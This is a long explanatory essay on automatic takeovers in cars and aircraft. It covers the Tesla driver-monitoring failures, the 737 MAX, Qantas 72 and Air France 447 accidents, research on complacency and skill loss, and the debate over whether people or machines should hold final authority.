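Shortly before midnight on 13 October, a Tesla hit a parked California Highway Patrol car on a motorway in Fairfield, where officers had closed several lanes after a fatal crash. Police video shows the Tesla speeding past flares and cones and into the back of the patrol car, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*. Two officers ran clear, and two inside the patrol car were seriously injured but left hospital the next day. Investigators said the 22-year-old driver was not drunk.

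The rest depends on the account of the driver, who told officers at the scene that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. KQED's opening sentence presents this as fact, but the police were still investigating. A driver who has just injured two officers has a reason to blame the car, so the car's logs would be much better evidence. They could show whether the feature was on, whether the car warned him, and whether his foot was on the accelerator. If his account is right, the monitoring failed to stop the car in time and the car failed to react properly to a closed lane. If the feature was off, the crash is not evidence against its monitoring, though any emergency braking still came too late or not at all.

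The other incident took place on a mountain pass in Canada and did not end in a fatal crash. Hughes (2026), in *Tesla FSD Foiled By Sunglasses On Driver Asleep At The Wheel*, says the driver's sunglasses defeated the monitoring. This is a press explanation that pictures of the driver can't confirm, but it is plausible. Driver cameras generally use infrared light, which passes through many dark lenses but not all, and the camera can't see the eyes through lenses that block it.

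A car can safely handle hidden eyes if its software treats them as missing information instead of as a sign that the driver is alert. Under the UN's two-sign rule, the car would then need other proof that the driver was awake, such as a deliberate movement of the steering wheel. Alert drivers in sunglasses would get more warnings as a result.

Good steering assistance also makes sleep harder to detect. A driver who falls asleep in an ordinary car soon starts to drift, which can trigger a lane-keeping system or take the car onto a rumble strip that wakes the driver. Lane centring prevents that drift. This may keep a sleeping driver alive for several miles, as it may have done on the Canadian pass, but the car then has to rely mainly on its camera and steering-wheel sensor to detect that nobody is watching the road.

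## How do automatic takeovers surprise people and cause accidents?

Even alert, well-trained people can lose track of what an automated system is doing if it changes its behaviour without making the change obvious. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) studied this problem in airliners, using surveys, incident reports and simulator experiments. It found that automation surprise is most likely when the system acts without having just been told to, the crew has gaps in its understanding of how the system works, and feedback about what the system is doing is weak.

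Crews usually discover the mismatch when the aircraft does something odd, rather than from their displays. For example, it may fly through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then the crew may have little time to recover.

*Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes a 1994 flight at Toulouse in which an Airbus A330 crew tested how the autopilot handled an engine failure just after take-off. With both engines running, the aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet a minute, and the autopilot used that rate to calculate a smooth path for levelling off at 2,000 feet. The crew then reduced one engine to idle, which left enough power to climb at only 2,000 feet a minute. At the same moment, the autopilot switched to its levelling-off mode, which had no limit on how far it could raise the nose, and it kept raising the nose to follow the original path. The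 pilots could tell that something was wrong but not what the autopilot was doing. When the captain disconnected it, the nose was more than 31 degrees up and it was too late to recover.

People can make things worse by acting against the system. At Nagoya in the same year, the pilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally selected a go-around, the climb that follows an abandoned landing, and then tried to keep descending. The pilot knew which mode was on but did not cancel it correctly. As it would with a gust, the autopilot countered the pilot's push on the controls by moving the stabiliser, the adjustable horizontal surface at the tail. The pilot and autopilot worked against each other until the aircraft stalled and crashed.

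Pilots told Woods and Sarter that automation was strong but sometimes silent, and hard to direct when time was short. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) considers what happens when it is also wrong. The software may respond correctly to the situation its sensors report while the aircraft is in a different one. "Strong" means the system has the authority to move the aircraft, and "silent" means the crew gets little indication of what it is doing. All three properties matter because a crew can overpower a system that is weak, or switch it off if they notice what it is doing.

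The accidents below involve erroneous activations, hidden activations and bad handbacks. In a hidden activation, the operator can't tell that the system is acting, whether or not it should be. In a bad handback, the system returns control at a time or in a state that the operator can't manage.

### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser to lower the nose. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from either one was enough to activate MCAS.

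On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT (2019), describes how the false reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, as the nose lifted. Alerts then warned that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crew had been dealing with these problems for about two minutes when the flaps came up and MCAS began pushing the nose down. Nothing in the cockpit identified MCAS as the cause, and the pilots' manuals did not describe it.

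The crew lowered the flaps again, which kept MCAS off, but they could not have known that. About two minutes later they raised the flaps. Over the next six minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain repeatedly trimmed it back up with a switch on the control wheel while the first officer read the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The aircraft crashed about nine minutes after the first activation, killing all 189 people on board.

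Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar failure, killing 157. By then the US regulator, the FAA, had told pilots to use two cutout switches to stop repeated nose-down movements. The crew apparently used the switches, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). But the switches also cut the electric trim that the pilots needed to bring the nose back up, and at high speed they could not move the stabiliser with the hand wheel. They appear from the flight data to have turned the electric trim back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS activated again five seconds after their last brief correction.

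Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise it and respond promptly. In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser but did not simulate the failed sensor, so the test pilots felt the nose drop without a stick shaker or conflicting airspeeds to distract them. Boeing followed guidance based on a response within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The flight recorders indicate that the Lion Air captain first trimmed the nose up about 11 seconds after the stabiliser began to move, and the Ethiopian Airlines captain about 12 seconds after. Both may have pulled on the control column sooner, but neither started the full procedure straight away.

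The false stall warning alone would probably not have caused these crashes. KNKT cites Boeing's records of 30 flights with stick-shaker activations between 2001 and 2018, 29 of them on older models. In 28 of those 29, the crew returned, diverted or continued to the destination, and the other crew's decision is unknown. Boeing's list may be incomplete and the causes may have varied, but the list suggests that crews can usually cope with a false warning if the aircraft doesn't also act on it.

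Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and stay off if they disagree too much. It now activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and pilots can always counter it with the control column alone. Pilots must also train for such failures in a simulator. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), the board's final report on the redesign, came out in November 2020, the same month the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again.

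### Two seconds on Qantas flight 72

The Airbus A330 has three units that supply its flight-control computers with airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. On 7 October 2008, one of these units on Qantas flight 72 began to send bursts of false values while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. The unit did not mark the values as invalid, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008*. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received a stream of fault messages and false warnings that the aircraft was stalling or flying too fast.

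Two minutes after the false values began, the computers responded to the supposedly high angle of attack by pushing the nose down. The captain pulled back on the sidestick, at first without effect. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, FlightGlobal reported, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011). A second, weaker pitch-down came nearly three minutes after the first. The crew could not rule out another, so they diverted to Learmonth and landed there 47 minutes later.

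The other two units worked correctly throughout, so the computers had enough good data to reject the false values. When a false value appeared, the software used the last good value instead for 1.2 seconds. But if another false value arrived just as that period ended, the software could accept it as real. The ATSB knew of no other case where this flaw had pushed the nose down in more than 28 million flight hours on this aircraft type and the related A340.

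In this case, a hard protection activated in error. Better training would not have helped the crew, because even a pilot who fully understood the fault could not have stopped the pitch-down in time. Airbus changed the software so that the same pattern of false values could not cause another pitch-down, and the manufacturer of the data unit improved the unit's ability to detect such errors. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened, and fastening them would have reduced the harm.

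### Air France flight 447 and the missing autopilot

On Air France flight 447, the automation handed control back when the crew was not ready for it. On 1 June 2009, at night over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the A330's pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The airspeed readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The flight-control computers also switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. The captain was on a break, and the two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in thin air, where small control movements have large effects.

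The pilots heard the disconnection alarm and saw conflicting speed readings, followed by a series of failure messages. The NTSB notes that the French investigators found that these messages did not help the crew diagnose the blocked probes or choose a procedure. The readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the pilot flying had raised the nose, the aircraft had climbed and slowed, and a stall warning was sounding continuously.

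The warning later stopped because the measured speed had become too low for the computers to treat as valid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the speed rose enough for the warning to start again. The aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

Airlines replaced the type of probe involved, and pilots now get more training in stall recovery and in flying by hand at high altitude. The investigators also asked the European regulator to study a dedicated warning that would help crews understand this kind of failure. According to the NTSB, the response to that recommendation was rated "partially adequate".

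### Why handback is hardest under overload

Woods and Sarter describe an "escalation principle", by which people have to monitor, communicate and decide more as a situation gets worse. Automation is also most likely to disconnect in unusual conditions, so it tends to hand control back when the operator has the least spare capacity to take it. *Cockpit Automation*, a page on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, adds that having to override automation unexpectedly can startle pilots and cause peaks of workload and stress.

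Automation can also mask the severity of a problem by correcting for it without showing how much correction is needed. Inagaki illustrates this with a 1985 case in which an engine failed on a Boeing 747 cruising at 41,000 feet near San Francisco. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust by lowering the left wing, while the pilots concentrated on their falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the correction stopped, and the aircraft rolled to the right and dived. The captain regained control only at 9,500 feet.

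On Lion Air 610, the captain had been trimming the nose up each time the system trimmed it down, but handed control to the first officer without mentioning this. In the 52 seconds after the first officer said "I have control", the system trimmed the nose down for a total of about 23 seconds, and the first officer trimmed it up for about ten. KNKT concluded that the lack of explanation contributed to the first officer's difficulty. Someone taking over from a machine also needs to know what it has been correcting for and what will happen when it stops.

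The time people need to recover their awareness is easier to study in cars. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites a review of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from automation. But a driver can grab the wheel long before understanding the traffic. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers asked to take over when there was no emergency took about 2 to 26 seconds.

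Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured awareness more directly. They showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct where the other cars were and how fast they were going. People's memory of the layout stopped improving after about 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car travels more than 200 metres in 7 seconds and about 600 metres in 20.

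These participants only had to watch, and they knew that a question was coming. An overloaded operator would probably need longer, and a pilot also has to work out which instruments to believe. Rowan's finding that workload rises for about half a minute after a planned switch also suggests a longer delay, although that study measured effort rather than awareness.

Designers can avoid handback by keeping the person on the task throughout. In shared control, a driver keeps steering while the system adds a guiding force to the wheel. De Winter and colleagues explain that supporters of shared control want drivers to stay involved so that they can catch the system's errors, even if shared control hardly improves their driving. But it can't help a driver who has fainted, and if the system follows a false reading, it will push the driver the wrong way.

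Other designs rely on a person to step in when the automation can't handle a situation. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst quoted in Breaking Defense, calls it unreasonable to expect someone to "do nothing 99 percent of the time" and then suddenly take over.

### Would better design have prevented these accidents?

The most obvious remedy is to use more than one sensor. This would very probably have prevented both 737 MAX crashes, because each aircraft had a second sensor that disagreed with the faulty one. With two sensors, a computer can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so the safest response is usually to switch the function off. That worked for MCAS because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. But on Air France 447, the autopilot switched off in response to conflicting data and left the crew with an aircraft they could not manage.

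Extra sensors also help less if the same cause can affect them all. Suppose a sensor gives dangerously false readings once in 100,000 flight hours. Two sensors that fail independently would both do so in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in a hundred affects both sensors, they would fail together about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Ice blocked the Air France probes at the same time. On the Qantas aircraft, two of the three data units were working, but the software still used false values from the third.

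Limiting the system's authority reduces the harm when the data are wrong. The limit has to apply to the total effect of repeated actions. MCAS could move the stabiliser again five seconds after the pilots stopped trimming, so although one movement was manageable, repeated movements could drive the stabiliser far out of position. How tight the limit can be depends on the system's purpose. A system that makes an aircraft easier to handle can work with little authority, but one that pulls a fighter out of a dive needs a lot of it for a few seconds.

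A clear announcement is meant to keep a takeover from happening silently. Inagaki proposes adding a level 6.5 to Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the system tells the person what it is going to do and immediately does it. This suits emergencies that leave no time for a veto. On Lion Air 610, a message that the system was moving the stabiliser would have directed the crew to the right problem, but a message that it was preventing a stall would have been false, because it would have relied on the same bad sensor. An announcement should therefore report the action first, then give the reason as a sensor reading that may be wrong.

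An announcement can also get lost among other alerts. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, advise designers to consider how each signal might mask the others. After the 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB recommended tools that would show pilots which action matters most when several alerts appear together. It also recommended that manufacturers test pilots with all the alerts that a failure would produce. Such tests should reveal before certification if pilots can't find the announcement. The Army pilots' mixed results with an elaborate display suggest that adding more detail would not solve the problem.

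The final remedy is one simple way to disconnect the system. The 737 MAX's cutout switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' own electric trim. A better switch would have stopped the automatic movements and left the pilots able to reverse them. Disconnecting can also hand control back badly, as on the Boeing 747, so the system should first show any large correction it is holding. Pilots cannot use a switch in time to stop a movement that lasts less than two seconds, as on the Qantas flight.

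### The rescues that nobody counts

Accident reports may make automatic protections look worse than they are, because a protection that prevents a stall may leave no public record. This concern has some merit for the Airbus protections. Nobody died on the Qantas flight, so the protections saved more lives than they took there if they prevented even one fatal stall in those 28 million flight hours. Air France 447 is also some evidence of their value, because the crew stalled the aircraft after the protection had switched off.

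This argument is much weaker for MCAS. Boeing added MCAS mainly to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s, which, according to KNKT, also spared pilots extra simulator training. Because it was not primarily a rescue system, there are unlikely to be many unrecorded rescues to weigh against the 346 deaths.

The records also leave out rescues by people. Woods and Sarter found that breakdowns between crews and automation happen from time to time but seldom cause harm, because pilots learn to work around them. The evening before Lion Air 610 crashed, another crew left Bali in the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, pointed out that the aircraft was diving. The captain used the cutout switches, and the crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand while the stick shaker kept going.

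The captain afterwards reported that the airspeed and altitude readings did not match, but did not mention the stick shaker or the switches. The airline's duty manager thought it was a routine technical problem, and the next crew took off in the same aircraft the following morning.

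## Do people rely too much on a system that will step in?

The crew who flew the faulty Lion Air aircraft safely to Jakarta depended on watchfulness and manual skill. People who work with automation for long enough may lose both. They may also take risks they would otherwise avoid, because they expect the system to rescue them.

Researchers call the reduced watching "complacency" and the extra risk-taking "risk compensation". Loss of skill is a separate problem, and each of the three needs a different measurement. An eye tracker can show that a driver watches the road less, but it can miss risk compensation, because a driver who follows the car ahead too closely may be watching it intently. Lost skill shows up only when someone has to work without the system. The remedies also differ. An alarm may bring a driver's eyes back to the road, but it can't restore a pilot's skill at flying by hand.

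### The hardest cases and the least practice

Designers often automate a job because they think the operator is unreliable. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an essay mainly about industrial plants, points out that designers still leave the operator with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. That usually includes faults nobody foresaw. The operator therefore gets the hardest cases but has less practice, because the machine now does the routine work that used to provide it.

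An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only monitored the plant for years may work like a beginner again. Diagnosis also gets harder, because a swinging gauge could come from a failing plant or just a clumsy adjustment. Bainbridge argues that a person taking over in an emergency needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload, but clumsy control adds to the workload.

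In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge worried that the next generation of operators would lack manual skills. The people then monitoring automated plants had often run them by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. Simulators help, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. Her final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

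Bainbridge offered mostly reasoning, but Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured how doctors performed without AI after they had got used to it. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors weren't randomly assigned, so something else may have caused the drop. It could also reflect complacency rather than lost skill, because doctors who were used to having growths highlighted may have searched less carefully.

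Office workers may have a similar problem. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 human-factors papers and concludes that people can forget how a business process works once software runs it. But much of that research concerns vehicles and industrial control, so the conclusion is still mostly a hypothesis for offices.

Automatic takeovers differ in how much practice they take away from the operator. Auto GCAS takes away almost none, because it flies the aircraft for only a few seconds in a pilot's career, if ever. A relief system that takes tasks whenever workload is high would leave the operator with plenty of practice in easy conditions but little in hard ones. Few studies of adaptive automation have tested people's skills afterwards, so nobody knows how serious this would be.

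Drivers who can choose when to use automation may use it less when driving is harder. In *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025), 29 people drove a simulator with a cruise control that adjusted to the car ahead. They could switch it on or off as they liked, and they used it for less of the time in complex traffic. Having to do mental arithmetic made no significant difference to how much they used it. Driving without it in difficult traffic should keep drivers in practice, but it also means they often have no help when driving is hardest.

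### How quickly people stop checking

People can become complacent about automation within half an hour. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people did a simulated flying job for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The software's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

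After about 20 minutes, people whose software had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures. The consistency seems to have encouraged them to stop checking. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whatever the software's reliability. This suggests that complacency is partly a way of managing a heavy workload, and it can be a reasonable one, since someone with three tasks has good reason to spend less time on the one that a machine usually handles.

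Monitoring may be harder in real work than in this experiment, because researchers have to make failures frequent enough to count. Bainbridge cites older research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. She also doesn't think designers should make the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it.

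### More automation, harder failures

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) summarises the main evidence on this trade-off, a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of a given job, or if it chooses and carries out actions rather than only interpreting information.

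More automation generally improved routine performance (average correlation 0.51) but worsened performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task themselves (correlation −0.34). Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Situation awareness also tended to fall with more automation. The correlations, which can run from −1 to 1, are based on rankings, so they measure how consistent the pattern was but not how much worse people did.

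The harm seemed greatest when the automation went beyond interpreting information to choosing actions, although very few experiments tested this. Every automatic takeover involves choosing an action. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 experiment, found a similar problem when the machine carried out the actions. People benefited most from this kind of automation while it worked, but they recovered worse from a failure if they had played no part in carrying out the actions.

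Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces, which they regard as essentially unpredictable. Most of the experiments also used students. These are good reasons not to expect the same numbers in a cockpit or control room, but the effect may still occur there.

Griffiths and colleagues then compared software that informs with software that acts, using a much larger group than usual. In a simulated air traffic control job, 204 students worked with one of two versions. For half of them, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft that might come too close, and the student decided whether to move one. For the other half, the software moved an aircraft itself. Both versions dealt correctly with 24 of 30 conflicts and missed the same six. Students whose software only highlighted aircraft resolved the missed conflicts faster, as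 the meta-analysis would predict.

The students also rated their workload, fatigue and trust every three minutes. After their workload or fatigue had risen above its usual level, they caught fewer of the conflicts that the automation missed. This is a problem for relief systems because they take over when workload is high, which is when operators are less likely to catch the system's mistakes. Students caught more of the missed conflicts when their trust was higher than usual, but an earlier experiment by the same group had linked rising trust to slower responses. A designer therefore can't treat a high trust rating as a reliable sign of complacency.

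### What drivers do with spare attention

Cars provide evidence from outside the laboratory. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, to compare ordinary driving with partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver has to supervise.

| Measure | Change with partial automation, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
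|---|---|---|
| Looking away from the road | 0.51 more | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Side tasks, in simulators | 0.76 more | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Side tasks, on real roads | 0.11 more | −0.07 to 0.29 |

Drivers looked away from the road more with the automation on, even when Vasta and Biondi excluded glances at the instrument panel. The increase in side tasks, such as texting, came mainly from three groups of simulator drivers and was not statistically significant on real roads. Mental workload was about the same with and without the automation, so drivers seem to have watched the road less without finding driving any easier.

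The longer field studies in the review suggest that habits may change gradually. One followed 19 drivers for up to a year. With the automation on, they looked away from the road more and were more likely to browse on their phones, although they did no more side tasks overall. In another, ten drivers handled their phones more with the automation on, but only in the later part of the driving. In a third, a group of 30 did more side tasks that needed their eyes or hands when the automation was on, but a group of 120 did not.

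Vasta and Biondi suggest that experienced users may get bored and look for something to do. If so, an experiment lasting an hour will underestimate the problem. Most of the studies also had a researcher in the car, which would discourage many people from picking up a phone. These averages also provide little information about extreme cases, such as drivers who fall asleep with the assistance on.

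### Does a rare rescue cause less reliance?

All of this evidence comes from automation that works continuously or handles routine events. An emergency system that acts once in several years could have a much smaller effect. Drivers still have to steer and brake on every trip, which maintains their attention and skill. Few see the system work often enough to form a habit of depending on it. Emergency braking is also unpleasant, which discourages drivers from relying on it for ordinary stops.

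But people can rely on a system that has never rescued them. Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots might fly more aggressively with Auto GCAS, and for that to happen, pilots only need to believe in the system. Early Japanese regulators had the same fear about automatic braking. A system that users have never seen fail may also seem perfectly consistent to them, and consistency produced complacency in the 1993 experiment.

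Anti-lock brakes show that risk compensation can occur even with a system that seldom acts. They automatically release and reapply the brakes when a wheel locks. In the 1980s, Aschenbrenner and Biehl compared Munich taxis with and without them. Drivers with anti-lock brakes had about as many crashes as the others, and observers found that they drove less carefully. However, a taxi driver can easily try out anti-lock brakes on a wet road and learn how much they help, whereas few people would risk testing automatic emergency braking by driving at an obstacle.

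None of these studies directly compares rare and constant help. A proper test would follow three groups of drivers for months, one with emergency takeovers only, one with continuous assistance and one with neither. It would measure where they looked, how closely they followed other cars, and how well they drove with the systems switched off. For Auto GCAS, the Air Force could compare how low and how steeply pilots dived in training before and after they got the system. A count of saves isn't a good measure of whether pilots rely on it too much, because a pilot who takes more risks gives the system more chances to save the aircraft.

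### When inattention cancels the benefit

Even a good rescue system can lose much of its value if people are less attentive. Suppose a group of drivers would have 100 crashes a year because they failed to notice a hazard. Automatic braking is designed to prevent half of these crashes, and it prevents 80% of that half. The other half involve hazards it can't detect, such as a car coming from the side. If the drivers stay as attentive as before, the system prevents 40 crashes, leaving 10 of the first kind and 50 of the second.

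Now suppose that the drivers relax and overlook more hazards of both kinds.

| Increase in overlooked hazards | Crashes the system is designed to prevent | Other crashes | Total | Net crashes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| 25% | 12.5 | 62.5 | 75 | 25 |
| 50% | 15 | 75 | 90 | 10 |
| 67% | 17 | 83 | 100 | 0 |
| 100% | 20 | 100 | 120 | −20 |

More generally, the benefit disappears when the number of overlooked hazards has multiplied by:

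1 ÷ (1 − share of crashes the system is designed to prevent × share of those it prevents)

If a system covers half of all crashes and prevents 80% of those, drivers would have to overlook about 1.67 times as many hazards to cancel the benefit (1 ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.8)). If it covered every kind of crash, they would have to overlook five times as many. Where there would be 100 crashes without the system, there would be 90 with it if drivers overlooked 50% more hazards of every kind, but 65 if they did so only where the system could help. Most of the danger therefore comes from hazards the system doesn't cover, so it matters a great deal whether drivers know what their car can't detect.

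The PARTS estimate for emergency braking comes from real crashes, so it already accounts for drivers becoming more careless about the vehicle ahead, if they did. It doesn't show whether they became more careless at junctions or on bends.

### Giving the task back

Designers can also counter complacency by returning tasks when the operator has time for them. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping workload within a suitable range, since too little can be as disastrous as too much. Teo et al. (2018), in *Enhancing the effectiveness of human robot teaming with a closed loop system*, apply the idea to robots that relieve an overloaded human teammate and hand back full control once the workload is manageable.

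Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested temporarily returning an automated task to people. Participants did three 30-minute sessions of simulated flying in which they steered and managed fuel while software monitored the engines. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In a second group, only people who had been catching too few of the software's failures took it over. For the remaining participants, the engine task stayed automated throughout.

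All participants caught few failures during the first 40 minutes of automation. Both groups that then did ten minutes of manual work caught significantly more afterward. The selective version is attractive because it leaves alone people who are already monitoring well, but it requires the system to detect its own failures. That is possible in an experiment, where the researchers plant the failures, but a system in service that could detect all its own failures wouldn't need a person to catch them.

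The improvement lasted into the final session, but that session ended only about 40 minutes after people gave the task back, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would need another turn every hour or every week. It tested whether people detected failures, not whether they kept their manual skills over months. The task came back to them at a fixed time or after poor monitoring, so the experiment also didn't test returning it when workload was low. In *Dynamic decision aiding*, Hilburn noted that early evidence of benefits for monitoring and manual skill came mostly from control and monitoring tasks, so it may not apply well to jobs that consist mainly of decisions.

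Low workload alone is a risky trigger for returning tasks to an operator, who may be doing little because traffic is light or because of exhaustion. In Griffiths and colleagues' study, students caught fewer missed conflicts when they were more tired than usual, so a system that returns tasks in quiet periods should check that the operator is alert. It should also leave the task with the operator for a while, since Rowan found that each switch takes some adjustment.

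Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose a form of automatic takeover for submarine crews who review cybersecurity alerts. Software would estimate the crew's workload from the boat's own data, such as its depth and the number of nearby vessels, and handle more alerts itself when the crew was busy. Conklin and colleagues recognise that this could teach people to approve whatever the software decides, so they would keep a record of every alert it handled and regularly have a person review a sample. They have not yet tested the design on a crew.

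Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if managers found that idea laughable. At one automated plant she knew of, operators were already switching to manual control at night unless managers were present.

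## Who is in control, and who answers for the result?

In an automatic takeover, the designers overrule the operator, the reverse of what happens when plant operators switch to manual control while the managers are away. If the takeover does harm, the operator may have been unable to stop it, and the designers may have known nothing about that particular flight or drive, so it can be hard to say who was in control or who should answer for the harm.

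### The case for final human authority

In *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, Inagaki (2005) credits David Woods and Charles Billings with the principle that people must keep final authority over automation. The main argument for it is that someone who is responsible for a result needs the authority to control it. US aviation rules make the pilot in command responsible for the safety of the flight, and Billings points out that they also give that pilot almost unlimited authority to carry out the duty. An FAA design standard gives the same reason for keeping the user in command, and adds that automation can fail.

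Billings also cited an airliner pilot who had to bank abruptly to 50 degrees to avoid a collision, and others who pulled harder than the aircraft's legal limits allowed. Nearly all of the latter recovered, though with damage to the aircraft. A limit that pilots could not override would have prevented these manoeuvres. The examples show that fixed limits can be dangerous, but a fair comparison would also count the pilots whom a limit would have saved. Billings also objected to engine controllers that cut an overspeeding engine to idle without checking whether the other engines were running, which he called potentially "insubordinate".

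Some manufacturers let pilots override the automation. According to Aviation Today (1999), MD-90 pilots could get emergency thrust by pushing the throttles past a bar, and Boeing 777 pilots could take direct control with one protected switch.

Billings wanted automation to monitor pilots, because people make mistakes too, and he did not rule out hard protection entirely. He wrote that designers should not remove the pilot's override "without truly compelling reasons", and much of the later dispute is about which reasons are compelling enough.

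### Authority without time to use it

Billings argued that responsible people need authority. Inagaki and Sheridan accept the connection but reply that authority is useless to someone who has no time or capacity to use it. Their probability model supports automatic action in some emergencies. They also argue that if an accident happens too fast for anyone to react, it is unwise to blame the operator merely because the rules gave that person full authority. They conclude that people shouldn't carry responsibility for decisions they had no real chance to make.

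A modern ground-proximity warning sounds 20 to 30 seconds before an airliner would hit the terrain, but a collision warning in a car may leave the driver only a few seconds. Inagaki adds that designers can't assume ordinary drivers have a pilot's training. Final authority is therefore more useful to an airline pilot than to most drivers.

Control can also shift between the pilot and the computer within one manoeuvre. Suppose an engine-failure alarm sounds while an airliner is accelerating for take-off. Below a speed called V1, the pilot should stop. Above it, the aircraft should take off, because too little runway is left to stop. The alarm may be false, and the pilot may misjudge it or hesitate. Inagaki compared the expected losses from leaving the decision to the pilot and to a computer. Well below V1, the pilot should decide, even allowing for human delay and error. If the alarm comes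 so close to V1 that neither can start braking in time, the computer should decide. In between, the answer depends on the error rates and the size of the possible losses.

A better display could weaken the case for letting the computer take over. In the model, if the cockpit shows "Go" or "Abort" instead of only reporting a failed engine, the pilot does as well as the computer even in the last moments before V1. But in a flight simulator, some people with this display still ran off the runway when they had full authority, while nobody did when the computer could take over.

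An instruction from someone in authority can also lead people to reject good advice. In July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over southern Germany. Both had the collision avoidance system TCAS, which could instruct the crews but had no authority to control the aircraft. TCAS instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended instead, because an air traffic controller had told them to, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

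In practice the two sides agree about many cases. Inagaki and Sheridan also favour letting people override the machine where possible, so a pull-up that the pilot can cancel would give Billings most of what he wanted. They disagree mainly about hard protections and forced handoffs from people who are awake and able to object.

### Control through reasons and responsibility

Meaningful human control requires that a system's behaviour respond to human reasons and be traceable to a responsible person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out these two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and neither requires the operator to make the final decision. The idea comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Veluwenkamp (2022) explains in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that its purpose is to avoid "responsibility gaps", in which nobody is morally responsible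 for what a system does.

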